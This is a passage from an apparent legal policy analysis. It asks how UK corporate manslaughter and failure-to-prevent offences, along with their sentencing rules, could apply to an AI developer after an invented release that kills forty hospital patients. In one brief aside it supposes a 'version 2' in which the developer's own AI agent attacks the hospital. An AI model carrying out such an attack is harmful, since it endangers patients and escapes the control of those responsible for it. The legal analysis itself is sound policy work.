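Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* points out that jurors give no reasons, so no judgment explains what "adequate" means. It is also risky to draw much from the trial of one small company under the older wording of the defence. But the company's failed arguments have close equivalents in AI. A developer might say that its engineers all care about safety, that general security rules covered the test, or that its monitoring had stopped other dangerous runs. A developer with a turnover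 of £10 billion shouldn't count on those arguments after forty deaths, given that they did not save a firm of 30 people from conviction over £10,000 in bribes.

### Who carries the doubt

When good practice is uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the case. The leading ruling on reversed burdens in safety law concerned Davies, who ran a plant hire firm and whose subcontractor was crushed to death by a reversing JCB. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more. LCCSA's *David Janway Davies v Health & Safety Executive* (2002) records the Court of Appeal's conclusion that this reversed burden was "justified, necessary and proportionate" and so compatible with the presumption of innocence.

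The court accepted that a jury might convict while it still had a reasonable doubt. It thought several reasons together made this fair, and the judges in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) later summarised them. Davies had chosen to run a business in a regulated field. The prosecution still had to prove that he owed the duty and had exposed someone to risk. He already knew the facts he needed for his defence. If he only had to raise the issue, the trial would turn to what the inspectors thought he should have done, and in complicated cases the defendant might be the only real expert. He also could not go to prison for the offence.

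The 2021 case tested this reasoning after a nursing home resident died from scalds in a bath. The company's barrister argued that the distinction between regulatory and "truly criminal" offences is arbitrary, that inspectors have ample powers to gather evidence, and that a director could by then be imprisoned for two years even if the jury was unsure of his guilt. The court refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. The reversed burden in health and safety law is therefore secure, but courts may not accept every new one.

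Much of the reasoning in *Davies* applies to AI developers, especially the point about expertise, since in some areas hardly anyone outside the leading companies has it. But part of that reasoning was that a regulatory offence carries less moral disgrace than a true crime, and that would not be true of the offence Slabe wants.

The defendant's knowledge is also a weaker reason for reversing the burden of proof when the defendant is an AI developer. Davies could explain how he had organised the reversing of a JCB, and jurors could judge whether that was enough. An AI developer can explain what it did, but it may be unable to prove that its safeguards were good enough, because the science of testing models does not yet give definite answers, as Anthropic admits of its own thresholds. Under a reversed burden, that uncertainty counts against even a careful company.

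### Does the defence reward paperwork?

Another worry is that a careless company could escape liability by keeping good records. The American legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduce wrongdoing, and that many may serve mainly to make a company look compliant and lower its liability. William Laufer had argued in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) that a company that buys enough compliance to protect itself from prosecution may then take less care, as an insured driver might.

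After the Skansen verdict, CMS advised companies to keep records of every discussion about compliance, if necessary by putting detailed descriptions in calendar entries. Such records help at a trial, but they don't prevent bribes. When Skansen's new chief executive introduced a proper anti-bribery policy, staff had to confirm by email that they would follow it. The managing director agreed, and a few days later he tried to push through the third payment, which failed because the chief executive was watching.

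AI developers could produce far more impressive documentation than Skansen did. Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

A jury can examine whether a company put its written policies into practice. In the Skansen case, prosecutors criticised policies that were stored on a server with no sign that anyone had read them. An AI developer's claims are easier to check than most because experts can run the same model again and try to defeat its safeguards, whereas a bank cannot recreate an adviser's decision to help a tax evader. Such tests are possible only if the developer has kept the model, the safeguards and the logs, so an AI offence should come with a duty to preserve them after a serious incident.

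Drafters could also copy health and safety law, which makes it harder for a company to defend itself with policies that exist only on paper. In *British Steel* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that an employer could not escape liability by showing that its senior people had taken proper steps if the people doing the work had not. But under this approach a company with a good system may be convicted because one team ignored it, a result the failure-to-prevent offences were designed to avoid.

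### Certain enough for criminal law?

People must be able to find out, with legal advice if necessary, what conduct the criminal law punishes. In *Misra* (2004), two doctors who had failed to treat a patient's infection argued that gross negligence manslaughter was too vague, because the jury decides whether the negligence was bad enough to be a crime. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. A general standard such as "reasonable" or "far below" can therefore be lawful without detailed rules, and the newness of an industry is probably not a reason to exempt it.

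Whether it is fair to hold a developer liable while safety practice is unsettled depends on the precaution it neglected. Separating dangerous equipment from the public, answering written warnings and finding out why the last accident happened are old duties, and a developer doesn't need a regulator to explain them. The legal standard is much less clear on how reliably a model must refuse a hacker's requests, or which test result should stop a release. Prosecutions for corporate manslaughter over these questions would usually fail, and rightly. A failure-to-prevent offence would be fair only if the government told developers in advance what it expected, as the Home Office did for fraud, publishing guidance almost ten months before the offence came into force.

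Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, or from a new regulator with power to enforce safety law, would also fall under section 8 of the 2007 Act. Parliament could go further and let the regulator issue approved codes of practice like those under the 1974 Act. If a company has not followed one of these codes, the court treats the breach as proved unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A developer could then use a better method than the code's, but would have to justify it.

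Detailed technical rules would date quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. A regulator would do better to start with procedure: sealing hacking tests and having someone independent check the seal, keeping logs, reporting intrusions by a deadline, and naming the person who may approve weaker safeguards. In the invented case, such guidance could have required a named senior person to answer the safety staff's warnings in writing before the release, and the jury would have had that answer to read. The guidance would still not have specified how strong the developer's safeguards had to be.

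## What the two kinds of offence have achieved

Courts have convicted several dozen organisations of corporate manslaughter since 2008, almost all of them small firms. Prosecutors have used the failure-to-prevent offences less often, but against some of the largest companies in Europe, and mostly through agreements that let the company avoid a conviction.

### Who prosecutors have convicted of corporate manslaughter

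The Crown Prosecution Service searched its files for England and Wales at the request of Mick Holder, a safety campaigner. In June 2024 it told him that 43 corporate manslaughter cases had concluded since the first in 2011, with 32 guilty verdicts and 11 not guilty (Holder 2024, *Deadly oversight*). The Service's yearly figures to 2023 show that prosecutions peaked at eight in 2015 and that there were none in 2018 or 2019 (*Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*).

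At least four more cases have ended since. A jury acquitted an NHS trust in June 2025. According to Kingsley Napley, UK Athletics pleaded guilty over the 2017 death of the Paralympian Abdullah Hayayei, and a day nursery pleaded guilty over the death of a 14-month-old in its care. A guttering firm was fined £450,000 in 2026 after an engineer was electrocuted. These cases bring the totals for England and Wales to at least 35 convictions and 12 acquittals.

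Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, counted cases across the United Kingdom up to April 2021, including those in which prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charge. She found 42 organisations prosecuted and 29 convicted, 20 of which had pleaded guilty. This is much better than the record of the old common law offence, under which prosecutors charged 30 companies and convicted eight. But nobody has prosecuted an organisation under the Act in Scotland, where it also applies.

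Whether 42 prosecutions are disappointing depends on which forecast they are compared with. Campaigners had projected about 45 cases a year, according to Holder. The government had expected 10 to 13 additional prosecutions a year, which it equated with 3 to 4 per cent of deaths at work. Roper thinks the percentage is the fairer measure, because deaths at work have fallen since the government made its forecast. That percentage implies 40 to 60 prosecutions over the decade she studied, so the actual number was just inside the range. Hébert, Bittle and Tombs (2019) are more critical in *Obscuring Corporate Violence*, comparing the 26 convictions of the Act's first decade with thousands of work-related deaths.

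The size of the defendants is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the Act against an AI developer. Of the 29 companies in Roper's count, 86 per cent had a turnover of £10 million or less. Only one, CAV Aerospace, was large by the standard of the sentencing guidelines, with a turnover of £73 million. The developer in the invented case has a turnover of £10 billion, nearly 140 times as much. Large organisations were the defendants in five of the 13 failed prosecutions.

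The victims have mostly been workers. By April 2017, only four prosecutions had concerned deaths outside the workplace, according to Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases*. There have been more since, and the victims have included care home residents and a six-year-old girl crushed by a badly installed gate. In each of these cases, the victim was close to the company's premises, product or service. Nobody has yet used the Act over deaths caused remotely by software.

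### Small firms that ignored warnings

The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, which had eight employees. One of them, a geologist, was taking soil samples in a deep pit when its unsupported walls collapsed on him. The Health and Safety Executive had warned the company about such pits, and its only director had been on the site shortly before the accident. The judge fined the company £385,000, about two and a half times its annual turnover, and it went into liquidation. Because the only director was so closely involved, the jury did not need to decide what "senior management" meant.

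The CAV Aerospace case is a better guide to how the Act might apply to a group of companies. In 2013 a falling stack of metal killed Paul Bowers, who worked in a warehouse that one of the company's subsidiaries ran at Cambridge airport. Managers at the subsidiary had repeatedly warned the parent company that stocks there were dangerously high. In 2015 a jury convicted the parent, and the judge fined it £600,000. So a company that controls the decisions behind a death can be guilty even if the victim worked for a subsidiary. Several leading AI laboratories belong to larger groups, and this precedent would help prosecutors if the parent company had set the launch date or refused money for safeguards.

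The people who run a company can go to prison when it is prosecuted, as happened at Greenfeeds, a food waste recycler. Two of its workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed in December 2016. In June 2022 the judge fined the company £2 million and said it had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. One of its owners, Gillian Leivers, was sentenced to 13 years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter and a safety offence. Her husband, the managing director, got 20 months for a safety offence, and a transport manager received a suspended sentence, according to Mondaq's *Directors And Managers*. Prosecutors presented the cases against the individuals and the company together.

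In all three cases someone had warned of the danger, as the safety staff do in the invented case. Juries evidently understand cases in which a death follows a warning. But a warning at a small firm reaches the people in charge almost at once, and prosecutors have had little practice proving who received one inside a large firm.

### Hospitals and an exploding mill

In January 2016, Mr Justice Coulson stopped the trial of Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust before the defence had to present its case. A patient had died in 2012 after a caesarean section, and the prosecution blamed the trust for how it had recruited and supervised two anaesthetists. The judge held that these failings were nowhere near grave enough to be criminal. The trust's defence had cost nearly £500,000. By contrast, some small companies have been convicted without sending anyone to court.

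The prosecution of North East London NHS Foundation Trust went further. Alice Figueiredo, a 22-year-old mental health patient, died in 2015 at Goodmayes Hospital, where staff had not dealt with a known risk that she would harm herself. In June 2025 the jury acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter and convicted it of a health and safety offence. Sikand and Briggs, in *Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)*, report that the jury deliberated for more than 125 hours, which they say equalled the longest deliberation in English legal history. No NHS body has been convicted of corporate manslaughter. Sikand and Briggs suggest that the service may be too complex for prosecutors to identify its senior management, or that prosecutors may not want to because the service is so well loved.

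The corporate manslaughter case against Wood Treatment Ltd also failed. An explosion destroyed the company's mill in 2015 and killed four people. Prosecutors blamed wood dust that the company had allowed to build up, but the judge held that they could not prove that the company's failings had caused the explosion, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The company paid a £12,000 fine for a safety offence. An AI developer could raise a similar doubt if nobody could reconstruct why its model had behaved as it did. If the developer had kept good logs, prosecutors would have better evidence than a burnt-out mill provides.

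### Why large organisations rarely lose

Many critics blame the requirement to prove that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant* calls this the biggest hurdle for prosecutors and says the Act has done little more than slightly widen the identification doctrine.

Roper instead blames the complex enforcement environment. After a death, prosecutors can usually take the easier option of charging the organisation with a health and safety offence. Prosecutions brought by the Health and Safety Executive succeed about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for corporate manslaughter. A large organisation with good lawyers can offer to plead guilty to the safety offence if prosecutors drop the manslaughter charge. JTF Wholesale, a retailer whose display hot tub gave two men fatal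 Legionnaires' disease, made such a plea and paid a £1 million fine.

The two explanations are compatible, since a prosecutor who doubts that he can prove the role of senior management is more likely to accept a lesser plea. Large companies are still punished. The British Safety Council counted more than 70 safety fines above £1 million in the three years after new sentencing guidelines took effect in 2016. The most likely result of a British prosecution over the invented case is therefore a conviction under section 3 of the 1974 Act, with the manslaughter charge dropped or lost. The families of the forty patients might find that inadequate, although it would still be a criminal conviction.

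### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. In his final report in 2024, the chairman of the public inquiry blamed decades of failure by governments and the building industry, and found "systematic dishonesty" among companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation.

On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had asked prosecutors to consider charges, including corporate manslaughter, against 54 people and 20 companies and organisations over the Grenfell fire, according to *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Prosecutors have promised to decide before the fire's tenth anniversary on 14 June 2027. London Loves Business' *Grenfell fire* reports that trials are unlikely to begin before 2029.

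The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell* says that the local council can be prosecuted but the housing ministry is immune. The 2007 Act does cover government departments, but it exempts public policy decisions, which would include much of a ministry's work on building rules.

Any Grenfell trial would be the closest test yet of how the Act handles a product that involves many organisations. Manufacturers made the materials, contractors chose and installed them, officials approved the work, and the landlord managed the building. Each can say that it relied on the others. The developer of an AI model, the firm that builds a product on it and the hospital that buys the product could make the same argument. A developer that hid bad test results would be in much the same position as a manufacturer that did. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that lawyers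 already expect trouble from the number of possible defendants and the "complex chains of responsibility".

Detectives have looked into more than 15,000 people and 700 organisations, and a team of 220 is still working on the investigation, according to LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges*. Even much smaller disasters take years to investigate. Two companies were charged with corporate manslaughter on 1 December 2026, nearly 11 years after part of Didcot power station collapsed and killed four demolition workers, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two companies and five people charged in connection with Didcot Power Station*. An AI model that caused a catastrophe would be long out of use after 11 years, and most of the people who built it would probably work somewhere else.

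### The Countess of Chester Hospital

In 2023 a jury convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, of murdering seven babies. Cheshire police then opened a corporate manslaughter investigation into the hospital. They widened it in March 2025 to cover gross negligence manslaughter by individuals, and that summer they arrested three former senior leaders of the hospital.

A public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall reported on 15 September 2026. She found a "complete failure at all levels" to use the procedures for protecting children, and concluded that earlier action would have saved some of the babies (Los Angeles Times, *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies*, 2026). Nobody called the police until May 2017, ten months after managers had moved Letby to office work. The inquiry criticised the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director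 for obstructing a police investigation and for not taking the consultants' concerns seriously (Ham, *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, 2026). All three were clearly senior managers, so it would be much easier to prove senior management's role in the failings, which has been difficult for prosecutors in other cases.

The case matters for AI because, if Letby's convictions are sound, the killer acted deliberately, like the criminal in version 1. Sikand and Briggs think causation would not be difficult to prove once a jury accepted that the hospital had given Letby opportunities to kill. The hospital's lawyers would certainly rely on the rule in *Kennedy* that a free and deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, which Sikand and Briggs do not discuss. Prosecutors could answer that a hospital takes charge of its patients' safety and chooses who looks after them. If a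 court accepted that, the precedent would help the families in version 1 only a little, because the developer neither employed the criminal nor looked after the patients.

Letby says she is innocent, and dozens of scientists have questioned the evidence against her. If the babies died from poor care instead, the hospital could still be guilty of corporate manslaughter, but the case would no longer bear on responsibility for other people's crimes.

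### The Post Office

The nearest precedent for harm by software is Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. It falsely showed shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts relied on its figures to convict more than 900 people who ran post offices of theft, fraud and similar offences. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. It also concluded that some employees of both companies knew, or should have known, that the system could produce false figures.

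The case resembles that of an AI developer in how the harm came about. One company supplied the software, another relied on it, and the harm passed through the decisions of investigators, prosecutors and courts. People in both companies had evidence of faults, but investigators, prosecutors and courts continued to act as though the software were reliable.

Police have been investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. No court has considered a corporate manslaughter charge over Horizon, and such a charge would face serious obstacles. The 2007 Act does not apply to anything an organisation did before 6 April 2008, and much of the misconduct happened earlier. Prosecutors would also have to show that suicide was not a free choice that broke the chain of causation. They could argue that someone ruined by a false accusation does not choose freely, and English courts have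 sometimes allowed juries to find that an attacker caused a victim's later suicide. The same question of causation would arise if a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself.

### Failing to prevent bribery

Prosecutors have most often used the bribery offence, and its record consists largely of deferred prosecution agreements, which have been available in England and Wales since 2014. The main outcomes are:

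| Company | Year | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bank | 2015 | Deferred prosecution agreement | About $32 million, including $7 million in compensation to Tanzania |
| Sweett Group | 2016 | Guilty plea | £2.25 million |
| Rolls-Royce | 2017 | Deferred prosecution agreement | £497 million, plus costs |
| Airbus | 2020 | Deferred prosecution agreement | €991 million in Britain, out of €3.6 billion in three countries |
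| Petrofac | 2021 | Guilty plea | £77 million |
| Glencore's British subsidiary | 2022 | Guilty plea | £281 million |
| Entain | 2023 | Deferred prosecution agreement | £615 million, including a charitable donation and costs |

Rolls-Royce's deferred prosecution agreement covered conspiracy to corrupt and false accounting as well as failure to prevent bribery, and Glencore's subsidiary admitted paying bribes as well as failing to prevent them. Skansen, a small refurbishment firm convicted in 2018, is still the best-known company to have argued before a jury that its procedures were adequate.

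Standard Bank's case shows how far the offence can reach. The bank was helping the Tanzanian government raise $600 million. Its sister company in Tanzania paid 1 per cent of that, $6 million, to a local firm whose chairman was a government official. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest frauds and bribes, did not allege that anyone at Standard Bank in London knew the payment was a bribe. The bank's procedures were at fault because they left the checks on the local firm to the sister company. An AI developer that left safety testing to a business partner would make a similar mistake.

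The Rolls-Royce agreement covered corrupt payments in several countries over more than two decades. The judge, Sir Brian Leveson, wrote that if the company escaped prosecution it was "difficult to see when any company would be prosecuted". He approved the deal anyway, mainly because of the company's extraordinary cooperation and its replacement of senior leadership. He accepted that a conviction would hurt the defence industry and innocent employees and pensioners, although he said this did not decide the matter. A large AI developer with government contracts would raise the same points.

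Cooperation made these cases manageable for prosecutors. Airbus gave investigators more than 30 million documents, and its deferred prosecution agreement came less than four years after the investigation opened. The company had a strong reason to help because a conviction could have shut it out of public contracts. Prosecutors would badly need similar help after an AI catastrophe, but they could offer an agreement only if Parliament added the new offence to the list of crimes these agreements can cover.

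The drawback is that nobody tests the company's conduct at a trial. Each agreement comes with a published statement of facts, but the company negotiates its wording. Courts have therefore said very little about which procedures are good enough, and developers would start with little more guidance than Skansen had. Individuals have also tended to avoid conviction. The Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation of people at Rolls-Royce in 2019 without charging anyone, and juries acquitted the executives tried after two smaller agreements, with Sarclad and Güralp Systems.

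### Tax evasion and fraud

The offences of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion came into force in September 2017. The tax authority brought the first charge almost eight years later, in August 2025, against Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport, in a case about claims for research and development tax relief. The trial is not due until 2027. Investigators had already opened other cases before the charge, so the delay shows how slowly an offence can lead to a prosecution when it depends on proving two other people's crimes.

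The fraud offence has no track record yet because it covers only frauds committed since 1 September 2025, and investigations of large companies usually take several years. Even a case that the Serious Fraud Office opened in the first month would probably not have reached a jury by December 2026.

### Are workplaces safer?

Fewer people die at work than before the 2007 Act. Roper gives the rate as 0.84 deaths per 100,000 workers in the year to March 2007, when 247 people died. It was 0.5 about five years after the Act, then averaged about 0.45. In a later year it was 0.38, with 123 deaths, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Victoria Roper on the UK Corporate Manslaughter and Homicide Law*.

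The death rate at work has halved since the corporate manslaughter Act, but Roper concludes that nobody can show how much of the fall is due to the Act. Deaths had already been falling for decades. In 1974, the year of the Health and Safety at Work Act, 651 employees died. Britain has also lost many jobs in heavy industry and gained more in services, which are safer. Holder thinks the campaign to jail negligent bosses helped to reduce deaths in construction from 151 in 1990 to 51 in 2023–24. He may be right about the campaign, but most of that period came before the first conviction under the manslaughter Act.

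Scotland offers a rough comparison, because the Act applies there but prosecutors have never used it. If prosecutions were saving many lives, the death rate would probably have fallen faster in England. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since Scotland has more fishing, farming and offshore work, and Scottish companies read about English cases.

### Is there less bribery?

Bribes are secret, so no figure comparable to a death rate can show whether there are fewer of them. A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Saville, a former Supreme Court judge, reviewed the Bribery Act in March 2019. It considered the Act excellent and the failure-to-prevent offence particularly effective, because the offence gave people inside companies a reason to insist on honest business. The committee criticised slow investigations and wanted the official guidance to clarify that "adequate" procedures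 need only be reasonable. Its evidence came mostly from lawyers, officials, companies and campaigners, who could describe new compliance programmes but not how many bribes those programmes had prevented.

A government survey of 500 small and medium-sized exporters, published in 2015, found that about two-thirds had heard of the Act or the corporate offence, but only about four in ten had introduced procedures to prevent bribery. Almost nine in ten said the Act had not affected their ability to export, which could mean that they were already honest or that they had changed nothing.

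The economist Stefan Zeume found more direct evidence in *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017). He compared British companies that did business in highly corrupt countries with other British companies. The first group's shares fell when Parliament passed the Act, and their sales in the corrupt countries later grew more slowly. Investors evidently expected the law to affect these companies, even though prosecutors had not yet charged anyone under it. The slower growth is consistent with companies giving up business they would have won with bribes, but some honest companies may also have withdrawn from countries that now looked too risky.

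The large settlements suggest otherwise. Airbus admitted failing to prevent bribery between 2011 and 2015, and Petrofac between 2011 and 2017. Both periods include the Act's first years, when lawyers were advising large companies about the new offence.

### What research says about corporate penalties

Researchers know more about inspections than about convictions, because inspections are common enough to compare. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces in California that inspectors had picked at random with similar ones that were not picked. In the years after an inspection, the inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that the inspections had led to job losses.

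Penalties can add to this effect, though not reliably. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that American inspections that ended in a penalty reduced serious injuries by about 19 per cent in the early 1980s but by only about 1 per cent in the 1990s. A 2016 systematic review of corporate crime more generally, by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, similarly found that new laws or punishments alone had weak or inconsistent effects, and that combinations of inspection, education and penalties worked best.

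Publicity also seems to matter. In a 2020 paper, Johnson studied press releases in which the American workplace safety regulator named companies that had received large penalties. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at similar workplaces nearby by the same amount as 210 inspections. A penalty cannot have this effect if nobody hears about it. When Holder looked up Greenfeeds in the Health and Safety Executive's database of convictions, the entry showed a fine of £0.00 and did not mention that two of the company's owners had gone to prison.

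None of these studies measured the effect of a rare homicide conviction on a very large company. Doing so would require many more such convictions than any country has.

### Do few convictions mean success or failure?

Like Slabe, law firms tend to value these offences for their effect on companies' behaviour rather than for the number of convictions. Kingsley Napley says that the threat of a corporate manslaughter charge has had a "transformative effect" on how businesses operate, but it gives no evidence for this and sells advice on the subject. Roper's contacts in legal practice told her that companies fear the stigma of a manslaughter charge. This is more useful evidence, although that fear might lead a company to spend money on lawyers as readily as on safety.

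Few large companies have been convicted of corporate manslaughter, and the difficulty of the cases explains this better than an absence of wrongdoing. If the offence had deterred large companies, they should seldom have committed serious safety crimes, yet courts fined companies more than £1 million dozens of times. Prosecutors also brought manslaughter charges against several large organisations and lost.

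The deterrent effect on small companies is less clear. Courts do convict them, and Roper found that 16 of the 29 convicted by April 2021 had since gone into liquidation or left the companies register. Some had stopped trading before sentence. An employer who knows this has good reason to take care. But about 145 workers died each year in the decade she studied, and roughly three companies a year were convicted, so even a careless employer could expect to avoid a conviction.

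There is stronger evidence that the bribery offence changed behaviour, because Zeume found a change without relying on case counts. The offence also gives companies regular practice in preventing bribery, because a multinational hires agents every week and its compliance staff can check each one. A single suspicious payment can start an investigation.

### A few very large developers

An offence that applied only after an AI catastrophe would not give developers that practice. There are few leading developers and catastrophes are rare, so a board might not see a competitor convicted for decades. People often discount distant, unlikely penalties, and directors racing to release models will worry more about a rival's next launch than about a trial that might begin 12 years after a disaster.

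Because there are few leading AI developers, a regulator could also inspect each of them several times a year, whereas workplace inspectors have to choose among millions of businesses. The whole industry would notice a single prosecution. Most construction firms never hear about another firm's conviction, but the boards of OpenAI's competitors all knew about the Hugging Face attack within days, and Anthropic reviewed its own past tests without a court order.

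The evidence on inspections therefore gives some support to offences that apply to near misses and unsafe testing, because developers could face them often enough to learn from them. It provides little indication of whether adding a manslaughter offence would improve safety further. Supporters of a catastrophe offence can fairly reply that deterrence is only one of its purposes, since the families of forty dead patients would want a court to say who was to blame even if the trial prevented no future harm.

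But the families would need the prosecution to succeed, and prosecutions of large defendants have a discouraging record. The developer could afford a defence many times more expensive than the Maidstone trust's, and prosecutors would face an unfamiliar technology and have a cheaper alternative charge. The bribery cases suggest that prosecutors would do better if the developer had a strong reason to cooperate, such as the threat of losing government contracts. But the case would then probably end in a negotiated statement of facts, approved by a judge, instead of a jury's verdict.

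## Fines, publicity orders and remedial orders applied to an AI developer

A judge sentencing an organisation for corporate manslaughter must impose a fine. The judge may also make a publicity order, which requires the organisation to announce its conviction, and a remedial order, which requires it to correct the breach and the failings behind it. Judges have used these powers almost entirely on small firms, whereas the developer in the hypothetical case has a turnover of £10 billion.

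### How a judge works out the fine

The 2007 Act sets no maximum fine. Judges in England and Wales must set the fine using the method in the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline, unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice.

The judge first places the offence in category A or the less serious category B, depending on how foreseeable a serious injury was, how far the organisation fell short of proper standards, how common such breaches were inside it, and whether more than one person died or was likely to die. The developer's offence would almost certainly be in category A, because forty patients died after its safety staff had warned it in writing. The developer might argue that the breach was isolated, but that would be unlikely to outweigh the other factors.

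The organisation's annual turnover then determines the starting point and the range:

| Turnover | Category A: starting point | Category A: range | Category B: starting point | Category B: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £450,000 | £270,000–£800,000 | £300,000 | £180,000–£540,000 |
| £2 million to £10 million | £800,000 | £540,000–£2.8 million | £540,000 | £350,000–£2 million |
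| £10 million to £50 million | £3 million | £1.8 million–£7.5 million | £2 million | £1.2 million–£5 million |
| More than £50 million | £7.5 million | £4.8 million–£20 million | £5 million | £3 million–£12.5 million |

The judge raises the fine from the starting point for factors such as cutting costs at the expense of safety, and lowers it for a good safety record, cooperation or steps already taken to fix the problem. In version 1, where a criminal uses the released model, the developer could also argue for a lower fine because events beyond its responsibility contributed to the deaths. It could not make that argument in version 2, where its own agent attacks the hospital.

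Next the judge considers the organisation's finances as a whole, and may lower the fine if the profit margin is small or raise it if the margin is large. The judge should normally add any measurable saving the organisation made by breaking the law, which for the developer might be the cost of the safeguards it left out. The judge also considers the fine's effect on staff, customers and the local economy, but not on shareholders or directors. Finally, the judge reduces the fine if the organisation helped the prosecution or pleaded guilty, normally by a third for a plea at the first opportunity.

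### The sum for a developer with a turnover of £10 billion

Taken literally, the table gives a starting point of £7.5 million, which is 0.075 per cent of the developer's turnover, or less than seven hours' revenue. The top of the range, £20 million, is 0.2 per cent, or less than a day's revenue, and an early guilty plea would cut it to about £13.3 million. A company with a turnover of just over £50 million would face the same starting point, which would be about 15 per cent of its turnover. Fifteen per cent of the developer's turnover would be £1.5 billion.

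Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, without proving that anyone died. For the developer, 3 per cent is £300 million, fifteen times the top of the British range of fines.

Even if a prosecutor brought one charge for each of the forty patients, a judge would not multiply £7.5 million by forty to reach the same £300 million. The total fine has to be just and proportionate, and the number of deaths has already helped to put the offence in category A.

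If prosecutors settled for a conviction under section 3 of the 1974 Act, the separate safety guideline would give an even lower starting point of £4 million for a large company in the worst category. That guideline has one advantage for an AI case, which is that it measures harm mainly by the risk the company created. In version 3, where nobody dies, the judge could therefore start from the same figure and would leave out only the increase for actual deaths.

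### How far a judge can go above the table

The Sentencing Council has not changed the figures since 2016, but since 1 June 2025 judges "should consider" going outside the range for very large companies. The old wording was that this "may be necessary". *Miscellaneous amendments*, the Council's reply to a consultation, traces the change to the Environment Agency, which argued that a £5 million fine hurts a company with a turnover of £200 million considerably more than one with a turnover of £4 billion. The original proposal covered safety, food and knife-sale offences, and the Council added corporate manslaughter at the Criminal Bar Association's suggestion.

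The new text has no multiplier, and judges are not allowed to simply scale up the figures for large companies. It also sets no turnover threshold for "very large". *Very large organisations and regulatory offending* (Green, Mallon and Patel, 2024) concludes from the case law that the lowest likely threshold is between £256 million and £427 million. The developer's turnover is well above that.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. 2BR's *Big fines may be getting bigger* (2025), a barristers' chambers commentary, says courts are now expected, not just allowed, to exceed the old ranges. Gough Square Chambers' *Sentencing VLOs* (2025) notes that the Court of Appeal had already said in 2021 that the figures for large companies do not apply to very large ones, but accepts that the new wording will make much higher fines easier to justify. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland had told the Council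 that different courts treated very large companies very differently, and the new wording, which gives no figures, is unlikely to change that.

Fines for other offences vary widely as a share of turnover. In 2021 one judge fined Tesco £7.5 million for selling unsafe food, which was 0.015 per cent of its £50 billion turnover, and another fined Southern Water £90 million for years of deliberate sewage dumping, which was about a tenth of its annual turnover. The same proportions would give the developer a fine of £1.5 million or £1 billion. Neither case is a close match, because Tesco's offence was much less serious than causing forty deaths and Southern Water's was deliberate. But in a 2015 pollution case against Thames Water, the Court of Appeal said the worst offences could justify a fine equal to a whole year's pre-tax profit, even if that came to more than £100 million, although the fine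 it upheld was £250,000. A fine of several hundred million pounds is therefore possible in the invented case. It would be bold, because no judge has ever sentenced a very large company for corporate manslaughter, and the developer would certainly appeal.

A developer might also have no profit, since some leading AI companies spend more than they earn. A strict reading of the guideline would then point to a lower fine, even if investors value the company at many times its revenue. But the judge has to look at "the economic realities of the organisation", and these surely include money that investors have already committed.

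A parent company's wealth can stop a subsidiary's fine from falling more easily than it can make one rise. CMS Law-Now's *The relevance of linked organisations in sentencing health and safety cases* (2019) describes a case in which the court refused to reduce a fine because of the losses of the defendant, NPS, since its parent could supply the funds. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court of Appeal held that another judge had been wrong to double a fine from £2.25 million to £4.5 million because of the turnover of the defendant's parent, Bupa Ltd. If the defendant were a research subsidiary with little revenue of its own, prosecutors would want to convict the parent too, as they did with CAV Aerospace.

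Fines for a failure-to-prevent offence would be calculated differently. For bribery, judges usually start from the gross profit on the corrupt contract and multiply it by a percentage that rises with the company's blame, up to 400 per cent. An AI developer has no corrupt contract, but judges can instead start from what a company saved by not having proper procedures. If the developer had saved £50 million by weakening its safeguards (an invented figure), and the judge used 300 per cent, the usual figure for the most blameworthy companies, the fine would be £150 million. An AI statute could usefully copy this method because it ties the fine to the decision that was wrong. Its weakness is that skipping a cheap precaution, such as sealing a test environment, would lead to a small fine even though it might kill as many people as skipping an expensive one.

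### Publicity orders

Under section 10 of the 2007 Act, a court can order a convicted organisation to publicise the conviction, details of the offence, the size of the fine and the terms of any remedial order. The court must first consult whichever safety regulators it considers appropriate, and must set a deadline. Disobeying the order is a separate crime, punishable by an unlimited fine.

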